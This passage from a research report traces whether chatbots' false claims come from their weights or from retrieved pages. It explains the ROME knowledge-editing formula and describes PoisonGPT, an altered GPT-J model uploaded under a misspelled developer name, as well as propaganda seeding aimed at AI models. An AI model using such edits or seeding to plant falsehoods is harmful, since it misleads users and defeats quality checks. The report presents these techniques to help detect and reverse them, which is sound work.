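They did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. The table gives results for a simpler probe that reads the activations at the first token of the answer, before any name has appeared in full.

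| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| New Wikipedia examples of the same kind | 0.91–0.92 |
| Two other question sets, each with a single available source | 0.92–1.00 |
| Passages that contradict the model's memory | 0.77–0.81 |
| Unrelated passages that happen to contain the answer | 0.72 |

The scores are highest when only one source is available, which is when an investigator needs the probe least. In the last test, a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, apparently because it had learned to look for the answer's words in the passage. The training examples contained some clues of this kind, since a classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67.

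When the model could have used either source, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. That fits the copying that Jin and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL, but nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the probe's attributions can't be scored. Brink and colleagues also report that the probe works less well on more natural text, where the answer isn't a clearly marked name. Each model needs its own probe, so someone investigating a newly released model would have to build and check one first.

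### ReDeEP's two scores

ReDeEP doesn't put each answer into one of two classes. It gives separate scores for the use of documents and the use of memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, designed it to find statements that a correct document doesn't support. For each token in the answer, it calculates

context score = cos(*x*, *e*)

memory score = JSD(*p*, *q*)

In the first formula, *x* is the model's final internal representation of the token, and *e* is the average representation of the 10% of document tokens that an attention head gives the most weight. The cosine is high if the two are similar. In the second, *p* and *q* are the logit-lens probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart they are, and so how much the layer changed the prediction. ReDeEP then combines the scores from selected heads and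 layers:

hallucination score = α × (sum of memory scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

The weights α and β are positive, so an answer looks suspect if it draws heavily on memory and little on the document. With three Llama models, a version that works on longer chunks of text scored 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people had checked against documents, and 0.74 to 0.84 on a second collection, Dolly. (On this scale, 0.5 is chance.)

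A re-test explained much of the RAGTruth result. RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summaries, and descriptions written from structured data, and models make far more errors in the descriptions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared ReDeEP on Llama 2 7B with a rule that ignores the answer and flags every description written from data.

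| Method | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | All three together | 0.73 |
| The simple rule | All three together | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | Answering questions | 0.64 |
| ReDeEP | Summarizing news | 0.58 |
| ReDeEP | Descriptions from data | 0.40 |

ReDeEP may therefore have mostly been detecting the type of task. It also needed tuning for each collection. With Llama 3 8B, settings chosen for RAGTruth scored 0.50 on Dolly, no better than guessing. Simple probes did about as well as ReDeEP but also fell to near chance on a collection they hadn't been trained on.

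A second objection is that a score can predict errors without measuring where the model got its information. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, point out that Sun and colleagues never checked this. LUMINA's context score measures how much the next-word probabilities change when random documents replace the retrieved ones, and its memory score measures how late in the network the final word emerges. Yeh and colleagues tested whether the scores behave as they should, for example whether the memory score is higher when the model has no documents. All the tests succeeded, but they compared averages over more than 65,000 tokens, and a real difference in averages can be too small to classify one sentence.

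Newer detectors outperform ReDeEP on RAGTruth. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports scores above 0.80 for a method that splits the activations into simpler features, and *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84. The second method checks text from models such as GPT-4 using a different model's activations, which can't contain a trace of where GPT-4 got a claim. A detector can therefore recognize unsupported statements well without revealing anything about their source.

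Natural errors are also harder to detect than errors made for a test. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected answers about documents of up to 94,000 characters from three models, including a commercial model with more than 150 billion parameters. A text classifier scored 99.6% on an older collection of errors that researchers had told a model to make, but only 66% to 69% on natural errors. Asking a language model to judge the answers worked about as well as the specialized detectors.

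ReDeEP's combined score can mislead someone tracing a false claim because it assumes that the documents are right. If the model faithfully copies a falsehood from a web page, the context score should be high and the memory score low, so ReDeEP doesn't flag the answer. The investigator should look at the two scores separately and treat them as a reason to test a particular page, for instance by replacing its false claim with another.

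### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching for facts in the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), along with an editing method called ROME. Applied to the Edison myth, the tracing works like this, with invented numbers:

1. The model reads "The light bulb was invented by" and gives "Edison" a probability of 0.80.
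2. The investigator adds random noise to the numbers that represent "light bulb", and the probability falls to 0.10.
3. The investigator repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation. If the probability rises to 0.45, that activation recovered half of what the noise had removed.

Meng and colleagues found a large effect in the middle feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that these layers retrieve the fact, and designed ROME to change it there.

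ROME treats one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, *W*, as a lookup table. A list of numbers for the subject, the key *k*, goes in, and a list that represents what the model recalls about it, the value *v*, comes out. To make the subject's key *k*\* produce a new value *v*\*, ROME replaces the matrix with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / [(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*]

The first bracket is the difference between the value the investigator wants and the model's current value. *C* describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the change's effect on them. The whole addition is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

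For example, suppose keys and values have only two numbers and *W* leaves every key unchanged. The light bulb's key is (1, 1), and the investigator wants its value to be (3, 1). Suppose also that the second number in the keys is more heavily used, so *C* has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (1, 0.25), and the formula adds 1.6 and 0.4 to the top row of *W*. The key (1, 1) now gives 1 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 3 for the first number, as intended. But another subject with the key (1, 0) now gives (2.6, 0) instead of (1, 0). An edit can therefore affect subjects unrelated to the claim if their keys are similar.

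### Using an edit as a test

Editing the model's stored knowledge lets an investigator estimate whether the retrieved pages would mislead a model that hadn't learned the myth, which comparing answers with search on and off can't show. The investigator changes the stored inventor from Edison to Westinghouse, whom the model never names by itself, and asks the question again with search off and on. For the search-on runs, it's best to replay the saved pages so that the edit can't change which pages the model retrieves.

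| Search off | Search on | Most likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Westinghouse | The weights determine the answer even when the pages are present | The edit is stronger than the original memory was |
| Westinghouse | Edison | The pages can produce the claim without help from the weights | The pages brought back the old memory, which the edit had only covered up |
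| Edison | Edison | The edit failed | The question itself suggests Edison |
| Edison | Westinghouse | The edit works only with some wordings | The result is a fluke, or a page mentions Westinghouse |

Suppose the model named Edison in 85% of answers with search off and 90% with search on, and that after the edit the figures are 3% and 88%. The model could produce the myth from its weights alone before the edit, and it can apparently still get it from the pages afterward, so the two are redundant causes.

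Whenever a page states the claim plainly, the expected result is the one in the second row. When Jeripity Venkata gave commercial models a single sentence that contradicted their training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85% if the models had first given their own answer in the conversation, so the investigator should start a new conversation for each run.

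Two controls make the test more convincing. One is to edit an unrelated fact in the same way. If the model also stops answering "Edison" after that edit, the editing has damaged the model. The other is to ask about the light bulb with irrelevant pages in the prompt. If the edited model answers "Edison" again, the longer prompt is enough to bring back the old answer, and the second row of the table is not evidence about the original pages.

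### What a successful edit doesn't show

Changing a fact by editing a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited the same facts in different layers. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer had almost no relationship to how well edits there worked. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

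One reply is that tracing identifies which activations can restore an answer, while editing tests where a change can override it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh a fact that comes from another. Hase and colleagues tried versions of the editing task that more closely resembled tracing. In one, the edit had to make the model give its original answer despite the noise. Tracing results did help predict success in that version, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

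Later evidence supports the more cautious view. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch optimized small interventions meant to make a model more truthful, and found that randomly chosen locations could work as well as those chosen by an interpretability method. Causal tracing can still show that an activation matters for a particular prompt, but a successful edit in the same place doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there.

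A successful edit isn't evidence that the original claim came from training either. ROME can make a model name Westinghouse, whom it had never credited before, so it could also install a claim the model had previously only retrieved from a web page. The evidence that the weights held the Edison myth is the model's answers with search off, before the edit.

Edits also tend to change less than they appear to. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues asked edited models questions that depend on the changed fact. For instance, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also give a different answer about the prime minister's spouse. The edited models usually repeated the new fact but often failed these related questions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard tests were too easy because they fed the model parts of the correct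 answer as it wrote. Under realistic conditions, editing methods succeeded about 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

The investigator therefore has to check the edit with several phrasings and related questions before using it as a test. If the model names Westinghouse as the inventor but still dates the invention to Edison's patent, part of the old memory is intact. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents takes longer, but in experiments by Slocum and colleagues it implanted claims more firmly than direct edits did, so it may work better for the same test.

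### Edits as the source of a false claim

Someone can also use an edit to plant a falsehood. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of the real developer, EleutherAI. The altered model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the change.

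A false claim planted by a knowledge edit is easy to mistake for contamination from pretraining, because the model makes the claim with search off and can be quite consistent about it. But checking the training data may find nothing, because nobody trained the model on the claim.

The simplest check is to compare the suspect file with the developer's official release. If they differ, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices, while a single ROME edit changes one matrix by a rank-one amount. Each row of that difference is proportional to (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, so multiplying a row by an estimate of *C* gives the direction of the edited key. To identify the edited subject, the investigator can compare this direction with the keys of suspected subjects, such as "the first man on the Moon".

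Without the original weights, detection is harder. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that removes the largest pieces, where a ROME edit is expected to be concentrated. This moved the edited models' output probabilities back towards the original ones. To check for damage, the researchers sampled 310 edits to Llama 3 and removed the 15 largest pieces each time. The resulting models did as well as the edited ones on six language tests. They also examined whether an edit can be detected by removing different numbers of pieces and counting how often the model's prediction changes.

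The method suits a single ROME edit because the change is concentrated. Changes spread over several layers, or many separate edits, leave a less obvious pattern. A company may also have made useful edits that it wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses these cases with a method that aims to undo chosen edits while leaving the others in place. It handles edits to one or several layers, made all at once or one after another. The experiments cover five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B. All of these methods need the model's weights, so someone who can only chat with a hosted model can't use them to rule out an edit.

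## The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known dispute about where chatbots get false claims concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian propaganda. Some researchers think the network is "grooming" AI models, while others think chatbots cite it only when they can't find anything better. Most of the studies count false answers and links, which doesn't show whether a claim came from training or from search.

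### The network and the grooming hypothesis

The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, with no original reporting.

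News stories often say that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. This figure is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, which found an average of 20,273 new articles every 48 hours and scaled that up to a year. The group thinks the true number is higher, because its sample left out some of the most active sites. The articles have very few readers, and one English-language site had about 955 visitors a month. The group concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI systems, and called the tactic LLM grooming.

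The hypothesis combines two routes, retrieval and training. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes an attack on chatbots' "retrieved data", but later explains grooming as saturating training data. Some coverage mentioned only training. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the articles "made their way into the bots' training data".

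### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false narratives that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It used three prompts for each: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Seven chatbots linked to the network's articles, in 56 answers altogether.

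Those percentages correspond to 151 answers that repeated a claim, so at least 95 of them had no link to Pravda. The true number is higher, because some of the 56 answers with Pravda links debunked the claim. The claims repeated without a Pravda link could have come from the weights, another website, a Pravda page that the chatbot didn't cite, or the prompt.

The dating test settles at least one case. In NewsGuard's audit, a chatbot cited a Pravda article from February 20, 2025 for the claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The audit was published two weeks after the article, far too soon for the claim to have come from pretraining. Narratives from 2022 or 2023 could have come from either pretraining or live search.

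The prompts also supplied many of the claims. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim that he had, although the app was never available in Ukraine. The audit didn't measure how often the chatbots accept false premises about Zelensky in general, because it had no control questions about claims that nobody had published. When a chatbot writes propaganda on request, the request may also be the source. The audit therefore shows that search contributed to some of the false answers, but it doesn't rule out training or the prompt as the source of most of the false answers.

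In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts or a coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules only partly support the last criticism. Under those rules, NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with just "a caveat urging caution", but as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation.

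NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that some people do approach chatbots with false assumptions or bad intentions. It combines the chatbots' results because it considers the problem industry-wide, and it offers researchers prompts on request. It also expects later replications to differ because new fact-checks appear and companies update their systems. This is a reasonable defense of the audit as a test of misuse. But the neutral prompts are the most useful for tracing the source of a claim, and NewsGuard didn't report their results separately.

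### The data-void explanation

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

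Of the chatbots' answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the link to support a false claim. All 34 answered narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The researchers argue that data voids explain this pattern better than grooming, which, if successful, would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

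The researchers did not test the chatbots with search turned off. All four could search the web, and the researchers let each one decide whether to do so. The researchers also asked for a list of links in every answer, but a chatbot can add links to something it wrote from memory.

Links are a poor measure of grooming through training, because a model that learned a claim from Pravda could repeat it without citing anything. The 21 false answers are more relevant, and the data-void explanation doesn't account for most of them, because 14 came from Gemini, which never linked to the network. Gemini may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or answered "yes" by mistake.

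The pattern in the links also depends on very few questions. Only five of the 13 questions produced any links to Pravda from any chatbot, and for three questions, Copilot linked to it all eight times it was asked. Ten of the 13 questions were narrow, so five picked at random would all be narrow about 20% of the time. The researchers' regression found a statistically significant effect, but it analyzed 416 answers, many of them near-repeats, rather than 13 questions. The results are consistent with a data void but don't establish that there was one.

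Alyukov and colleagues call the study preliminary and acknowledge its small sample and narrow choice of claims and chatbots. They can't fully rule out hallucination or a campaign aimed at particular data voids. They consider hallucination unlikely because they saw no invented links and because several chatbots supported the same false claims. The second reason is weak for yes-or-no questions, since two chatbots can agree just by both wrongly guessing "yes".

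The 5% shouldn't be read as a correction of NewsGuard's 33%, because the two tests used different prompts, chatbots and scoring rules, and the claims had become better known. None of the 32 answers about Truth Social in the April test linked to Pravda, possibly because NewsGuard had published its debunking of that claim by then and its audit had helped fill the void.

### Newer claims and larger samples

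In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on more recent claims. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. They put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

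Under the scoring rules, an answer counted as a debunk only if it began by correcting the claim, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One answer from Meta AI, for example, didn't count because it repeated a fabricated story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

The dates of the claims make search the more likely source of the remaining errors. One false claim, that Ukraine had shelled its own historic monastery, was only about a month old, so pretraining probably couldn't have explained a chatbot repeating it, though all six rejected it. A claim from December 2025 is less clear, because some models available in July had training data from early 2026. The test also can't separate the effect of search from the effect of the question, because it didn't include a run with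 search turned off and half the questions assumed the claim was true.

NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a claim. The sources may have caused these failures, but obscure topics could also lead to both bad sources and bad answers. An investigator could test which explanation is right by rerunning the questions without the state-aligned pages.

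*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 6,000 questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers. The answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from propaganda, and even less often when they were ordinary questions about Ukraine. Some answers linked to Pravda sites, but far more linked to reliable news. These results suggest that any grooming has had a limited overall effect, but they don't show how much of that effect comes from training and how much from search.

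The choice of questions can produce a very different result. The Global Disinformation Index deliberately asked about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage for its report *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Many of these answers included warnings or attributed the claim to a Russian source. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%.

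GDI also tried something close to an ablation by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one, but Claude agreed with the claim about as often with the list (10 of 34) as without it (13 of 34). Other pages may have repeated the claims, or the questions or Claude's weights may have been enough to produce them. With only 34 pairs of answers, the test could also have missed a real effect.

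The strongest evidence against data voids as a general explanation comes from Latvia. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analyzed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews about the country's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. They cited these sources most often on well-documented topics, where a data void is an unlikely explanation. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile sources, far behind openly Russian state media and institutions.

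This doesn't refute the data-void explanation for false claims, because the answers in Latvia were generally factual. An assistant may cite the Kremlin's website to report accurately what a Russian official said. The researchers attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants select sources. One reason is that citations of hostile sources didn't increase as the election approached.

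### Whether Pravda reached the training data

The research on Chinese propaganda showed that state media text gets into training data, but the evidence for Pravda is weaker. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl had only 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 therefore probably learned little from the English-language site through Common Crawl, although developers may have collected its pages in other ways.

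DFRLab tested memorization with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, whose knowledge ends in December 2023. That was too early for most Pravda articles, so the team tested two other Russian sources:

- **RT**, the Russian state broadcaster, published an article in January 2023 about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
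- **Doppelgänger**, a Russian influence operation, ran a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The team couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its content.

The RT result makes it harder to attribute a model's false claims to Pravda. The network copies material from outlets such as RT, so a model could repeat a claim from its training data even if that data included no Pravda pages.

The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web access on 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. The test was not specific to the Pravda network. Claude models did best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Because the models could not search, differences between them must come from their weights or from how they respond to the questions, some of which were deliberately manipulative.

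### Seeding and data voids together

A data void and deliberate seeding are compatible explanations, because a chatbot's error may require both. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a nonexistent Danish pilot said to have died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Hardly anything about a pilot of that name existed online before Russian state media invented the story, and several chatbots then repeated it. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, considers this a case of propagandists exploiting a void.

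These invented figures show how often a chatbot might repeat such a claim:

| | No reliable coverage | Reliable coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **False pages online** | 40% | 6% |
| **No false pages online** | 4% | 2% |

Removing the false pages would lower the rate by 36 percentage points where there is no reliable coverage. Publishing reliable coverage would lower it by 34 points even if the false pages stayed up. So even if chatbots repeat the claims only in data voids, that doesn't make seeding harmless. The NYU Abu Dhabi experiment also involved both factors, since the researchers chose subjects with little coverage and planted the pages.

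Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument about intent. Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject, so it doesn't seem to aim at data voids. But a network that copies indiscriminately will still fill some of them.

Sadeghi reports that by May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian narratives, using other unreliable sources. This suggests that other sources can lead chatbots to repeat the same narratives without Pravda. If so, removing Pravda alone would change little.

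### An experiment that would decide

An experiment to settle the dispute would need several dozen narratives that the network has spread, some older than the model's training cutoff and some newer. The investigator would write a neutral question about each, along with one about an equally plausible claim that nobody has published. They would save the pages that the model retrieves for the real claims, and then collect at least 20 answers per question under each of these conditions:

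| Condition | Result to look for | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | The model supports the older real claims more often than the invented ones | Training contributed |
| Saved pages, unchanged | The model supports the real claims more often than with search off | The retrieved pages contributed |
| Pravda pages replaced with unrelated ones | Support falls | Pravda contributed through search |
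| Every page that makes the claim replaced | Support falls further | Other sites contributed too |
| Saved pages plus one reliable report | Support falls | The lack of reliable coverage contributed |

The newer claims provide a check on the search-off test. The model can't have learned them in pretraining, so if it also supports them more often than the invented claims, the real claims are probably just more believable. The investigator should compare narratives rather than individual answers.

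This would show whether a claim came from training or from search, but not whether a claim learned in training came from Pravda or from RT. To find that out, researchers would have to train two copies of an open model, one with Pravda's pages and one with unrelated news in their place, and question both with search off. A third copy, trained without any pages that make the claims, would show how much the other outlets contribute.

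Removing the network's pages from training data is practical. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data was filtered to exclude Pravda's domains, along with others under EU sanctions. The Russian-language text was also filtered by topic, so comparing this model with an ordinary one wouldn't isolate Pravda's effect. That would require two copies of a model whose training data differed only in the network's pages.

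## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Once an investigator knows where a false claim came from, the operator can choose a repair that addresses that source. The times and costs in this table are rough because they depend on the company and the model.

| Where it acts | Repair | Time | Cost | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Block or demote a page | Hours | Low | One search system | May hide accurate pages on the same site |
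| Search | Correct the page at its source | Days | Low | Every service that fetches it again | Copies keep the error |
| Search | Require independent sources | Weeks | Moderate | All topics | Drops true claims that only one page reports |
| Search | Decline when evidence is thin | Weeks | Moderate | Topics with little coverage | More unanswered questions |
| Search, later also weights | Publish reliable material | Days to months | Moderate | Every service that finds it | May spread the rumor |
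| Weights | Filter the data and retrain | Months | Very high | New models only | Removes accurate text too |
| Weights | Fine-tune on corrections | Days to weeks | Moderate | One model | The model may forget other facts |
| Weights | Unlearning | Days to weeks | Moderate | One model | Can lower general ability |
| Weights | Knowledge editing | Hours to days | Low | One model | Can change related facts |
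| Finished answer | Output filter | Hours to days | Low | One product | May block accurate discussion of the claim |

An output filter checks what the model has written, so it can work wherever the claim came from.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the Edison myth is in a chatbot's weights, but the operator blocks the page it cited. The chatbot still credits Edison, now with a different link or none. In GDI's test, for example, excluding 191 sites barely changed how often Claude agreed with the false claims. Blocking the page does little harm, but the operator may think the problem is solved because the page no longer appears in the citations.

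The opposite mistake is worse. If the weights hold the correct history and the myth comes from a web page, the operator could spend two weeks training and testing a new version that repeats the myth as soon as it retrieves the page. Jeripity Venkata's tests showed that correct knowledge in the weights is weak protection against a page that contradicts it. The unnecessary retraining may also damage the model's knowledge of other facts.

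A replay with the page replaced is an easy way to predict what blocking the page would do. If the claim still appears both in the replay and with search off, the operator will probably have to repair the weights, and perhaps the search as well.

### Repairs to search

A correction by the publisher reaches more services than a block does, but not immediately. Doubao, for instance, kept citing the Fudan team's articles for days after they were deleted.

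A company can also stop answering the question. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. That prevents the reported errors, but a reworded query might still produce an error.

A rule requiring two independent sources would stop a lone page like Germain's, but not a network that publishes the same story on 150 sites, unless the system recognizes the sites as one source. The rule would also delay true news that only one outlet has reported.

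Making a model more skeptical usually makes it act on true information less often too. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), researchers gave models genuine and false notices, including a false one that a university was closing for two weeks, along with requests to act on them. Llama 3.1 8B took the harmful action in 77.5% of cases. A warning in the prompt lowered this to 56.4%, and adding protective training to the warning lowered it to 12.9%. But correct actions on genuine requests fell from 97.5% to 91.1% with the warning, and to 76.0% with both. The researchers advise against combining the warning and the training.

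### Fact-checks as a repair

A published fact-check can help improve a model's answers within days through search, and later through training. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once the fact-checks are in the training data.

The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* gives figures for this effect, based on 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications by influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, and 76% of the others. They repeated disinformation in only 3% of all answers, but another 16% left it unclear whether the claim was true. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from turning vague answers into clear rejections.

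The overall rejection rate was 81%, which implies that only about 19 of the 63 fabrications had been fact-checked. Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that have spread widely, and other news coverage of those claims could have helped the models reject them. The models echoed the vocabulary of corrections published within their training windows, which is evidence that the corrections reached them through training. Distinctive vocabulary can accidentally mark where information came from, but the preprint describes this analysis as exploratory.

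### Filtering before training

*TildeOpen LLM* blocked sanctioned and propaganda domains but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and removed the clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

Other sites had probably copied the blocked domains' articles. Removing whole topics catches those copies, but it also removes accurate articles about history and war. Because the topic filter applied only to Russian, false claims could remain in the training data in any of the model's other 33 languages. Only a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the filters would show whether they reduced false claims.

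Promotional claims for filters need the same check. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), a press release about the company's own webinar, promotes guardrails as "completely" detoxifying models.

Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million GPU hours. Few developers would repeat that to correct one false claim, so filtering the training data mostly protects the next model.

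### Training on corrections

Fine-tuning an existing model on true statements takes much less computing than training a new one. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that leaving the false statements out of further training isn't enough. They taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and in one experiment continued training without mentioning the affected countries. The number of answers with a planted capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

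Training on the true capitals worked better, at least on direct questions. In another experiment, the corrected models preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then used the models in a game. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities.

| Model, after training on the true capitals | Right capital picked in the game |
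|---|---|
| Had first learned false capitals | 10.8% |
| Had never learned false capitals | 88.4% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

The planted capitals had mostly disappeared, since the game selected them only 25 out of 825 times. But the model had become so unreliable on the subject that its answers were useless for the game.

This experiment was unusually harsh because the false statements had replaced the true ones, whereas a real myth appears alongside accurate accounts. When Tian and Rizoiu added the false statements to the true ones instead, the corrected models got 82.7% right in the game. The results come from a few runs of one model, but they are a good reason to test a corrected model on tasks that depend on the corrected fact.

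### Unlearning, and why answers come back

*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. Gradient ascent, a simple method, adjusts the weights to make the model less likely to produce that text. Another, negative preference optimization (NPO), uses the unwanted answers as examples of what not to produce.

Developers mostly use unlearning for private or copyrighted material, where having no answer is acceptable. For a false claim, they usually want the model to give the true answer, which unlearning doesn't supply. A model that has unlearned the Edison myth might make up another inventor. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example in which a model treated with gradient ascent answered a question about where the Acropolis is by repeating the word "always".

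Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models with both direct and indirect questions. An indirect question might ask which continent a person's country is in after the model has unlearned the country. They measured

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

Forget quality is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, so a fall from 80% to 20% gives 1 − 0.20 / 0.80 = 75%. For NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality was 71.9% on direct questions, 60.6% on questions that linked two facts, and only 26.8% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

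Rewording a question can bring back an answer the model was trained to forget. *TULIP* (2026) reports that the forget quality of the unlearning method NPO and a variant dropped sharply on rephrased questions. Its own method, which changes the model's internal representations, held up much better.

Compressing the model can also undo the repair. Companies often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, a process called quantization. Qian and colleagues found that this restored 82.3% of the direct answers that NPO had removed from Llama, though the repair stayed almost intact with some other combinations of model and method. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) found that 4-bit compression raised accuracy on facts supposedly forgotten through gradient ascent from 2.8% to 26.2%. This happened when they compressed a separate adapter, but not when they first merged it into the model.

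Khan and Sohel's own method resisted compression, but accuracy on facts the model was supposed to keep fell to 4.5%, compared with 52.1% for gradient ascent. Qian and colleagues found a similar trade-off, and none of their six methods combined good forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact general ability.

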